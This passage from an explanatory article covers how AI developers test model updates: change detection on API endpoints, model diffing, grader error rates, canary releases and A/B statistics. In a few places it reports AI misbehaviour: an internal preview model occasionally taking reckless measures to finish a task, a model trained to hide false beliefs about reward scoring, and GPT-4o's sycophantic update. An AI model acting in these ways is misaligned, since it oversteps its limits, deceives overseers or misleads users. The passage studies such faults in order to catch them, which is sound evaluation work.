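Chauvin and his colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models by training them on between 1 and 512 real conversations, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher S, or its equivalent, than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

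| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for tracking and the algebra questions overlap heavily, so the overall scores do not establish that tracking is more accurate. The difference in cost is certain. Tracking was also clearly better at finding some very small changes. It reliably detected when researchers had deleted one weight in 1,024, while model equality testing needed half the weights to be deleted. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that changes the weights far less.

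The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues check 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. They flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay fixed.

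These are suspected changes because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Two of the companies said they could not share details, and two did not reply. One of the 37 was probably a harmless change in how the service displays tokens, since the probabilities stayed the same.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return them. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, so that the model sometimes writes one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The method reached an AUC of 0.90 on an extended version of TinyChange and cost about $2.20 a year. When the researchers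 watched 53 endpoints for 23 days, they found eight lasting changes. The provider's public log confirmed that one of these came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

None of these tests shows what changed or whether the change is serious. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart they scored on coding problems. The warmer assistant would fail all of these tests without the engineers learning anything new.

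### Describing what changed

Model diffing can describe in words how a model has changed. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that need only the models' replies. Both start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.

In the language-model approach, a separate model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. Software groups similar differences, and the model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "the candidate gives shorter answers".

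The other approach uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often name a feature, such as "table formatting". The researchers passed both sets of replies through the same reader model with a sparse autoencoder attached, and picked out the features active much more often for one set than the other.

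They then checked each hypothesis *h* on 500 new pairs. A judge model read each pair and gave a verdict J: 1 if the described behaviour appeared more strongly in the model that the hypothesis named, −1 if it appeared more strongly in the other model, and 0 if it did not apply. From n verdicts they calculated

frequency: f(h) = (pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy: acc(h) = (pairs with J = 1) / (pairs with J ≠ 0)

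Earlier work combined frequency (f) and accuracy (acc) into one score, the share of pairs with J = 1 minus the share with J = −1, which equals f × (2 × acc − 1). This score can mislead because very different behaviours can get the same value. A behaviour that appears in 3.4% of pairs and always in the right model scores 0.034. So does one that applies to every pair but points to the right model only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

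The 3.4% figure comes from comparing Qwen 2.5 7B with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had made the copy harmful more generally. Both approaches detected the harmful advice. The hypothesis applied to 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%) and was correct for all 17. Only the language-model approach detected that the copy's replies were about one-seventh as long as the original's.

Both approaches failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They detected real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never appeared in the model's replies to these prompts, so no method that reads only those replies could have detected it.

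The comparison closest to a real release was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview of the next one. Both approaches showed that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed this by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations also became more common, rising from 5.2% to 11.1%.

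The choice of prompts matters as much as the method. Suppose again that one user in 200 is both upset and mistaken, and that the warmer assistant misleads an extra 12.1% of them. A sample of 500 ordinary prompts would include two or three from such users, and most likely produce no extra wrong replies. If all 500 prompts came from upset and mistaken users, the engineers could expect about 60 extra wrong replies. But they would have to suspect the fault before they could choose those prompts.

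### Keeping invented differences off the list

A language model asked to find differences will usually propose some, whether or not they are real. If it proposes 135 and each gets an ordinary significance test, about seven will pass by chance even if none are real. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. One model proposes a difference after reading about 20 pairs of replies. Another model, which isn't told which version wrote a new reply, scores how well that reply fits the proposal's description of each version. A difference is reported only if the scores separate the two versions under a stricter threshold, which limits false discoveries to about 5% of those reported.

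The researchers first tried this on a model secretly prompted to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one surviving proposal identified the persona, though a persona written into the prompt is easy to detect.

A harder test used a copy of Llama 3 8B with ten facts rewritten, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. An ordinary yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change, but in free text the edited model repeatedly turned to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it was more likely to justify harm. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method correctly found no differences on questions about values and personality, but it did find somewhat worse answers to prompts about real people and things.

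Pope and colleagues warn that their method covers typical replies and may miss rare failures. The method costs about $0.09 per proposal, so developers can afford to repeat it with other prompts.

### Looking past the replies

A developer can also look at what happens inside the two models, which might have exposed Gemma's hidden assumption. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It learns one list of features and uses it to reconstruct the internal activity of both models as they read the same text. Each feature i has one vector for model A and another for model B, and their lengths show which model uses it:

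R_i = ‖d_i(A)‖ / (‖d_i(A)‖ + ‖d_i(B)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it belongs to A. Training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models, so it tends not to learn the features unique to one model, which a comparison is meant to find. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model alone. They were also the first to compare models with different designs in this way.

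The researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. To check that a feature affects behaviour, they turned it up or down while the model wrote. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, turning up one feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, though it then mostly made up the text instead of reproducing it. This feature is their best evidence that the method can find differences they had not known to look for.

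Most of the features that seemed to belong to one model, however, did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied with the random starting point. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two of three otherwise identical training runs. A more serious problem for a release is that the method had trouble in early trials that compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, because a release candidate is often a fine-tuned version of the current model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that fine-tuning can change how a model represents an old concept, and that current methods cannot distinguish this from a new concept. It recommends treating such features as hypotheses until someone has checked them.

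*Diff Mining* is simpler and suits fine-tuned models better. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the internal activity alone and compare only the logits. Both models read the same ordinary web text, and at each position x the researchers compute for every token v

Δ_v(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original

One method is to list the 100 tokens whose scores increase most between the two versions at each position, then count which tokens are listed most often over about 30,000 positions. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of an article about something else. The method can find such changes even if the word never appears in a reply.

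The researchers tried it on a model that others had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about how AI trainers score answers. One belief was that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even where it makes no sense. "Chocolate" came eighth on the list, and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another belief, came fifth. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

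That result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the answers when they matched words to beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know where to look but would still have to work out what was wrong. For the warmer assistant, the list might be full of the affectionate words the engineers expected, with no hint that the model now agrees with false claims. The method also requires both models' full scores and, for now, models that divide text into the same tokens. A developer comparing two of its own versions can meet these requirements, but most outsiders can't.

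### Grader errors

Once diffing finds a possible fault, people have to decide whether it is harmful. The size of a difference is a poor guide to harm, since Gemini's extra tables were several times as common as Qwen's harmful advice but far less important. If the fault is harmful, the engineers need a grader to count how often it occurs, though graders make mistakes.

Two numbers describe those mistakes. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of faulty replies that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good replies that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true misbehaviour rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of replies that the grader will flag as

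p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

When a fault is rare, almost all replies are good, and the last term dominates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a grader with those error rates looked for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, it would flag about 9 of the 10 faulty replies and about 3,200 good ones.

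If the fault is three times as common in the candidate, the grader flags about 17 more replies per 100,000. But with 100,000 replies from each version, chance alone would typically make the two totals differ by about 80, so the engineers would not notice that the fault had tripled.

The same formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate from the flagged one:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

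Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. To use it, the engineers have people label a sample of replies, then compare those labels with the grader's. This works well for common faults, but for rare ones they would need to know the grader's specificity very precisely. If people label 1,000 good replies and the grader wrongly flags 3.2% of them, the uncertainty in that figure is about 560 per 100,000, which is 56 times the rate they are trying to measure.

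If the grader makes the same mistakes on both versions, its false flags cancel, apart from random noise, when the engineers subtract one version's rate from the other's. But the grader could easily make more mistakes on the warmer version. If it is looking for agreement with false beliefs, it might mistake sympathy for agreement and flag more good replies. If its false flags rose from 3.2% to 3.5%, the warmer version would seem to have 300 more faults per 100,000 replies, even though its honesty hadn't changed. The engineers should therefore measure the grader's errors separately for each version.

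For rare faults, the grader needs to produce very few false flags. OpenAI's grader must have done so in at least some cases, because Replay's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 flags per 100,000 simulated replies, and the false flags cannot have exceeded that total. A developer with a worse grader can have people review every reply it flags. In the example above, they would read about 3,200 replies instead of 100,000.

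Rereading does not help find the faults that a grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes graders that caught only about 18% to 22% of the kinds of fault that people had found in assistants that carry out transactions over several turns. If such a grader flags 10% of conversations, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on how many of its flags are false. If it flags none, the engineers have learned almost nothing, so a zero on a safety report is reassuring only if somebody has shown that the grader can recognise the fault.

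### Whether diffing would have caught GPT-4o's flattery

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest in their introduction that model diffing "could have hypothetically flagged" the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in time to fix it before public release. They did not test this. GPT-4o was not among the models they compared, and outsiders cannot access its internal activity.

In the closest experiment, they took a direction for sycophancy found in Llama, translated it through the crosscoder, and used it to make Qwen sycophantic too. This shows that the crosscoder can match the same trait across two models, but not that the method would pick out that trait on its own as the difference between an old model and a new one. Comparing a model with its updated version may also be the kind of task their crosscoders did poorly on.

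Methods based on reading replies would have had a better chance of finding the flattery, because it shows in the text. Kempf and colleagues used such a method to find harmful advice that appeared in only 3.4% of pairs. If the flattery was at least that common on the prompts chosen, a similar comparison would probably have listed it.

Someone would still have had to recognise the entry as a problem. It might have read "the new version is more supportive and affirming", below a note about longer replies, and a team that wanted a friendlier assistant could have seen it as an improvement. A fair test would be to give the list to reviewers who did not know how the update turned out and record whether they would have stopped the release.

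## Canary releases: limiting who is exposed and seeing rare harms

Engineers cannot learn from old conversations how a lonely user responds when the warmer assistant comforts them, so they eventually have to run a canary release, often to about 1% of users. They want the group to be small enough to limit the harm from a bad candidate but large enough to detect that harm, and these aims conflict when the harm is rare.

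### Assigning users and building a control group

Routing software can pick the users with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software joins each account number to the name of the release, hashes the result and keeps the last four digits, which run from 0000 to 9999. The 1% of users with 0000 to 0099 get the candidate. Returning users get the same version without anyone having to keep a list. To widen the release to 5%, the engineers raise the cut-off to 0499, and everyone who already had the candidate keeps it. Including the name of the release prevents the same 1% of users from being the first to try every new version.

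The engineers could hash each request instead of each user. This suits a change of chips or serving software, which users should not notice. It works poorly for testing a warmer personality, because users would see both personalities in one conversation.

A candidate is better compared with a control group on newly started machines than with all of the 99% of users still on the stable version. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Nikhil Kaul and Andrew Phillips of Google warn against comparing a new release with machines that have been running for a long time. Users of Kayenta, a free tool that Google and Netflix built to judge canaries automatically, typically start three new machines for the candidate and three more for a control group on the stable version. A machine that has just started may be slow because it has not yet stored the data it uses most, so if only the candidate ran on new machines,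 it could look worse for that reason alone. Groups of equal size also carry similar loads, which matters because a server's load can slightly change a language model's answers. In the example, users with numbers 9900 to 9999 could form the control group.

The two groups usually share databases and networks. A candidate that overloads a shared database also slows down the control group, so the difference between the groups understates the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed limits.

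### Waiting, comparing and deciding

A canary has to run through the service's busiest hours, because performance problems mostly appear under heavy load. It also has to be short enough for the release schedule. A team that releases every day cannot run each canary for a week, and Google strongly advises against running two at once because their effects can mix. The period each metric covers should be no longer than the canary itself. Google gives the example of a team that judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour. The hourly figure would include errors from an unrelated fault shortly before the canary began, which could lead the team to reject a good release.

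Google suggests choosing no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reveal problems that users would notice. It also suggests using different measures at different stages. At first, when the engineers know least about the release, the group should be small and the measures should catch obvious failures, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages, with more users, can use subtler measures. For the warmer assistant, the first stage might check for empty replies, long delays and a jump in complaints, and the next might check how often the assistant agrees with false beliefs.

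Kayenta, which works with the release software Spinnaker, makes the comparison automatically. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the rules of the default *judge*, the part of Kayenta that decides. For each measure, the judge takes a series of values from each group, such as the average response time in each minute. It applies the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group's tend to rank higher. From this it estimates the difference and a 98% confidence interval. It flags the measure only if the whole interval lies beyond a tolerance band that extends a quarter of the estimated difference on either side of zero.

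Suppose the candidate seems to be 200 milliseconds slower, which makes the tolerance band 50 milliseconds on either side of zero. The judge flags the measure if the interval runs from 90 to 310 but passes it if the interval runs from 20 to 380, even though the estimated delay is the same. Engineers can also set a minimum ratio so that the judge does not flag real but small differences.

The judge then works out a score for each group of measures:

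group score = 100 × (measures that pass) / (measures counted)

If three of four safety measures pass, the safety group scores 75, and if every speed measure passes, the speed group scores 100. With a weight of 60% on safety and 40% on speed, the candidate's total is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 100 = 85. The engineers might decide in advance to promote any candidate that scores 95 or above, roll back any that scores below 75, and have a person decide on the rest, including this one. They can also mark a measure as critical, so that a bad enough result on it sets the total to zero.

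Automation lets a company judge far more releases than its staff could. A Netflix engineer quoted by Kaul and Phillips expected Kayenta to make thousands of judgements a day. Automation also stops a hopeful team from explaining away a bad chart. But the rules favour the candidate when the data are poor. Kaul and Phillips write that a canary should do at least as well as the control group, whereas the judge passes any measure unless it detects that the canary did worse. In one of Spinnaker's examples, a release that is 23% slower passes a limit of 20% because the measurements are noisy. Missing data can also help a candidate. If a grader breaks and sends no figures, the default settings leave its measures out of the count, and a group with no figures gets the full score. Engineers can prevent this by marking the data as required. The judge also fails any canary in which at least half of the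 measures have no data.

Frequent checks cause the opposite error, because a team that looks every hour and stops at the first bad result will reject some good releases by chance. A/B tests have the same problem.

### How rare a harm a canary can find

Kayenta's tests work for frequent events, such as delays, but are almost useless for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. If neither group has a case, Spinnaker's judge records the data as identical and passes the measure. If the candidate has one case and the control group has none, all but one of the values are still zero, and the difference is far too small to reach 98% confidence. For such harms, the engineers have to count cases and interpret the count.

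If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and each conversation is a separate chance, the probability of seeing none in *n* conversations is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

With p = 1/100,000 and n = 100,000, this is e⁻¹, or 0.37. So a canary of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing the harm completely. To cut that chance to 5%, the engineers need

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

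and therefore n ≈ 3/p, or 300,000 conversations.

Rearranging the same equation gives the *rule of three*. If there are no cases in *n* conversations, the engineers can rule out rates above about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce no cases less than 5% of the time. A canary of 100,000 conversations with no cases could therefore still miss a harm that occurs three times per 100,000. On a service with three million conversations a day, that rate would mean 90 cases a day after full release.

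If engineers see one case of a harm in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000 (a 95% interval). The update may not have caused the case, since the stable version could have the same fault. If the harm is serious, one case is still a good reason to pause and investigate, because more people could get hurt while the engineers wait for statistical significance.

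To show that the candidate is worse than the stable version, the engineers need many more conversations. For rare events at rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the size of each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the stable version's rate is 1 per 100,000 and the candidate's is 2, the formula gives about 2.35 million conversations in each group. The expected counts are then about 24 cases in the stable group and 47 in the candidate group, a gap of about 23, while chance alone typically moves the difference by about 8. A larger control group reduces the number of candidate conversations needed, but even with unlimited data on the stable version, the same approximation gives about 1.6 million.

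At three million conversations a day, the waits would be:

| Share of traffic on the candidate | Conversations per day | Wait for 300,000 | Wait for 2.35 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 10 days | 78 days |
| 5% | 150,000 | 2 days | 16 days |
| 25% | 750,000 | 10 hours | 3 days |

More common faults are much easier to find. In the earlier example, warmth added about 60 wrong replies per 100,000. If the stable version misled users 50 times per 100,000 conversations and the candidate 110 times, about 35,000 conversations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A 1% canary would reach that number in little more than a day.

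These figures assume that someone recognises every case. If complaints and graders together catch one in five cases, the engineers need five times as many conversations, or 1.5 million for a 95% chance of noticing a harm that occurs once in 100,000. A grader's false alarms raise the number needed further.

The formulas also assume that conversations are independent, which is wrong if a harm depends on who the user is. Suppose the warmer assistant reinforces the delusions of one user in 100,000 and is harmless to everyone else. With three million users, a 1% canary includes 30,000 of them, and the chance that it contains nobody at risk is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. Running the canary for longer would not help, because each user stays on one version and the same 30,000 people would keep coming back. The engineers would have to add new users to the canary.

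Larger groups also expose more users to harm, because a canary reveals a rare harm only after it happens. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the engineers have to accept an average of three, however they spread the conversations over time. This is reasonable if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is a suicide. Google similarly cautions that its own calculation, in which a release that fails 20% of requests does little damage at 5% of traffic, covers the service's availability and not incidents such as a data leak. For the gravest harms, the engineers therefore have to rely more on deliberately attacking the model and running targeted tests before release.

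### Harms that appear late

A canary can also miss a common harm if it ends too soon. Suppose the company gives the warmer assistant to 1% of users in the first week, 5% in the second, 25% in the third and everyone after that. If emotional dependence takes six weeks to become visible, the checks before each expansion won't detect it, and everyone will have had the assistant for at least three weeks by the time it appears in the first users. Bad financial advice and hidden flaws in computer code can take much longer to cause visible damage.

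Google recommends that a canary for a system that does long jobs, such as video encoding, last at least as long as one job. By the same rule, a canary for a chat assistant would have to last as long as the harm takes to develop. Few companies would wait that long for an update to a product they change every few weeks.

A less demanding remedy is to promote the candidate but keep a small random group on the stable version for several months. This does not prevent slow harms, but it lets engineers trace them to the update, because outside events affect both groups. However, the company has to maintain old versions, and *Canary Release* advises keeping the number in service to a minimum.

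### Who goes first

So far, chance has chosen the canary group. In practice, companies often pick people they can reach easily or trust.

Staff are usually the first canary group. They report faults in detail, and the company can reach them quickly if something goes wrong. They are good at finding failures in the work they do. For example, during early use inside Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview occasionally took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. But few employees will turn to their company's test model during a personal crisis, so a staff canary would probably miss the warmer assistant's worst fault.

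Volunteers bring in more kinds of use and have agreed to the risk, but they tend to be enthusiasts who forgive faults and know how to phrase a request. Free users are numerous and more varied, and companies have a commercial reason to test on them because little revenue is lost if they leave. However, it may be unfair to always give the least tested version to people who cannot pay.

New customers have no older version to compare with, so they won't be annoyed by the change, but they also can't report that the assistant has got worse. Anthropic chose this group for a commercial test in April 2026, when it showed its coding tool as unavailable on its $20 plan. The company's head of growth said the test covered around 2% of new sign-ups, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

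None of these groups is a random sample of users. The engineers can still apply the rule of three, but the limit it gives holds only for people like those in the group. For example, a month with no observed harms among staff rules out common harms to staff, but not to other users.

### Choosing by trust instead of chance

Random selection works badly when the danger comes from the users. Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a new model to break into computer systems. A random 1% of three million users has a 26% chance of including at least one such person, who may be able to do great damage alone. Cutting the number of users by a factor of 100 does not make an attack 100 times smaller, and rolling back the model does not recover stolen data. Developers of models with strong hacking abilities have therefore begun to choose their first users by name.

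Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It decided not to release the model generally, citing a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploited them. A random canary could not have given defenders this head start. Security may not have been the only reason for the limits. Nolan mentions the restricted rollout, along with outages and usage caps, when describing speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power.

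Anthropic also had to find out whether its safeguards would stop misuse, which it could not learn from well-behaved partners. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, according to a passage quoted in Simon Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. The public could then probe the safeguards while a failure would do less damage. This tests the safeguards before the more dangerous model is released, though attackers have less reason to try hard against a weaker model. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model, for general use with safeguards. It reserved Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, for a small group that already had access to the preview, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

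OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a shorter stage of this kind after two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small set of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, and the administration had lifted the restrictions by July 8.

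Accounts of the government's role differ. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participating companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI shared their participation with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official's statement that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI went along with the request as a short-term step but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems.

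The preview was well suited to OpenAI's question of whether legitimate users could still get their work done under GPT-5.6's safeguards. These can pause a reply while a larger model reviews the conversation, and they sometimes block legitimate security work that resembles an attack. Trusted companies that do such work every day can answer the question better than a random group of users, most of whom would never trigger the safeguards.

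A preview limited to vetted partners cannot show how often strangers will try to misuse the model, or how often they will succeed. If 20 vetted companies have no incidents, that is mainly evidence of good vetting. To look for weaknesses, OpenAI had to use outside experts and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated attacks. OpenAI would also learn little from the partners' work about lonely users, children or people asking about their health, because it offered the preview through its API and coding tool, and not in ChatGPT. Since the partners were not randomly assigned, OpenAI could not assume that a difference between their results and other customers' came from the model.

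### Official rules on staged release

The US government has since June 2026 had a policy on part of this sequence. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. It concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates on the basis of their hacking abilities. A developer that takes part can do three things:

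- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- choose, together with the government, the partners that get early access

The 30 days therefore come before the partners' stage, not directly before public release. The order sets no minimum size or length for that stage and no test that a model must pass before the developer widens access. It also rules out reading this section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. A chat assistant that has only become warmer would not be covered.

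The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more kinds of risk. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the English text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists staged access as one example of a safety measure (Measure 5.1) but does not require a canary. A company might begin with vetted users and expand "based on post-market monitoring". The monitoring methods the code suggests include user feedback, channels for anonymous reports and rewards for finding faults. Companies commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model as necessary if they find that its risks are no longer acceptable.

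Measure 7.6 could affect canaries more directly. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier case that the risks were acceptable, it must finish a full new risk assessment before making the change available on the market. The measure contains no exemption for small releases. If giving a change to 1% of customers counts as making it available, which seems the natural reading, the company could not use the canary as evidence for that assessment. It would have to rely on replay, shadow runs and other tests that expose no customers. Most routine updates, including a change of tone, would probably not trigger the measure.

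## A/B tests: what user measures show and what they miss

A canary release can show that the warmer assistant does no obvious damage, but not whether users prefer it to the curt one. To find out, the engineers run an A/B test and compare how the two randomly assigned groups behave, such as how often they press the thumbs-up button or return the next day.

For this purpose, the engineers need A/B test groups large enough to measure a modest improvement, and they have to keep the test running even when an early lead looks convincing. A canary release can use a small group because the engineers are only watching for trouble, and they stop at the first sign of it. A candidate that users can't tell from the stable version would pass the canary, but it wouldn't be the improvement the engineers meant to build.

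### Estimating the difference

The estimate is the candidate group's average minus the stable group's:

Δ = average(candidate) − average(stable)

Suppose 50% of users give the stable version a thumbs-up and 51% give the candidate one. Users were assigned to the versions at random, so only the version or luck can explain the gap of one percentage point. The *standard error* is the amount by which luck alone typically moves the estimate. For rates near 50%, with n users in each group, it is about √(0.5/n). With 40,000 users in each group, the standard error is about 0.35 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points.

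The engineers can work out the number of users in advance. If p is the usual rate and δ is the smallest change they want an 80% chance of detecting, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this gives 39,200 users per group. Detecting a change of half a percentage point takes four times as many.

Ratings complicate this because many users never rate anything. If one user in ten does, getting 40,000 raters per group requires 400,000 users per group. The warmer assistant may also change who rates. An annoyed user might press thumbs-down on a curt assistant but not rate a kind one, and then the two sets of raters are no longer random samples of the same population. Measures that cover every assigned user, such as the share who return the next day, avoid this problem.

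### Guardrails and non-inferiority tests

One measure is rarely enough to decide on a release. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule that the music service Spotify uses, which combines four kinds of measure:

| Kind of measure | Spotify's example | For the warmer assistant | Result needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
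| Success | Minutes of music played | Thumbs-up rate | Better than the stable version |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Share of factual questions answered correctly | Not worse by more than a set margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash | Share of replies that fail | No significant worsening |
| Quality | Whether the groups have the expected sizes | The same | No sign that the test itself is broken |

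Spotify measures podcast listening to check that people aren't just listening to more music and fewer podcasts. It also checks every success and guardrail measure for deterioration.

Guardrails use a *non-inferiority test*, in which engineers start by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least the margin and release it only if the data rule that out. Suppose the margin is one point of accuracy, and the candidate's estimated loss is 0.4 points, with an interval from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 0.4. An ordinary test would show no significant loss. The candidate fails the non-inferiority test, though, because the interval includes losses of more than one point. Noisy data therefore make a release less likely, whereas under Kayenta's default rules they help a canary pass.

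The engineers can't determine from the statistics what margin to choose. Even a margin of one percentage point would allow up to 30,000 more wrong answers a day if each of the service's three million daily conversations contained one factual question.

Teams also need to handle multiple success measures differently from multiple guardrails. Suppose a team tests 20 success measures at the 5% level on a candidate that improves none of them, and will release it if any one appears to improve. The chance of a release is then 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the measures are independent), so the team has to use a stricter threshold for each measure. Guardrails don't need a stricter threshold, because the candidate must pass all of them, and adding another can't make a bad candidate more likely to pass.

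Extra guardrails make a test more likely to reject a good candidate. If a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, its chance of passing all five is 33% (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and his colleagues therefore correct for this when they plan the test. Raising the chance for each guardrail to 96% would keep the overall chance at 80% or more, but it takes almost twice as many users.

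The quality check can reveal harm as well as broken software. If engineers split users evenly but end up with data from 50,000 on the stable version and 48,500 on the candidate, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The candidate may be crashing before it records anything, in which case the data leaves out the 1,500 users it served worst.

Some companies instead combine all their measures into one score. This prevents contradictory results, but Schultzberg and colleagues note that developing such a score usually requires long research and broad agreement within the company. For the warmer assistant, someone would have to decide how many thumbs-ups make up for one wrong answer about a medicine.

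### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the engineers look at the result once, at a sample size they fixed beforehand, and few people wait that long when they have a live dashboard. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) reproduces the dashboard of a test in which both groups had the same version. The result still crossed the 95% threshold at one point, and anyone who stopped the test then would have reported a difference that did not exist.

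Early results fluctuate by chance, so a team that stops at the first significant result often acts on a difference that would have faded with more data. Checking twice, at equally spaced points, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%, and checking ten times raises it to about 19%. Johari and his colleagues found that the rate can more than double at 10,000 observations and that it reaches 100% if the test can go on forever. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows that checking after every ten people severely inflated the false-alarm rate in simulated surveys with no real effect.

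*Sequential tests* account for repeated checks. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) describes two families of them. In a *group sequential test*, engineers plan a few checks and use a stricter threshold at each than a single test would use. With five equally spaced checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

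The other family allows a check after every user. Johari and colleagues use a version called the *mixture sequential probability ratio test*, which keeps a running score:

Λ = (probability of the data if the versions differ) / (probability of the data if they don't)

The versions could differ by any amount, so the numerator of Λ is an average over many possible differences. The engineers report a difference when Λ reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. If they accept a 5% rate, the threshold is 20.

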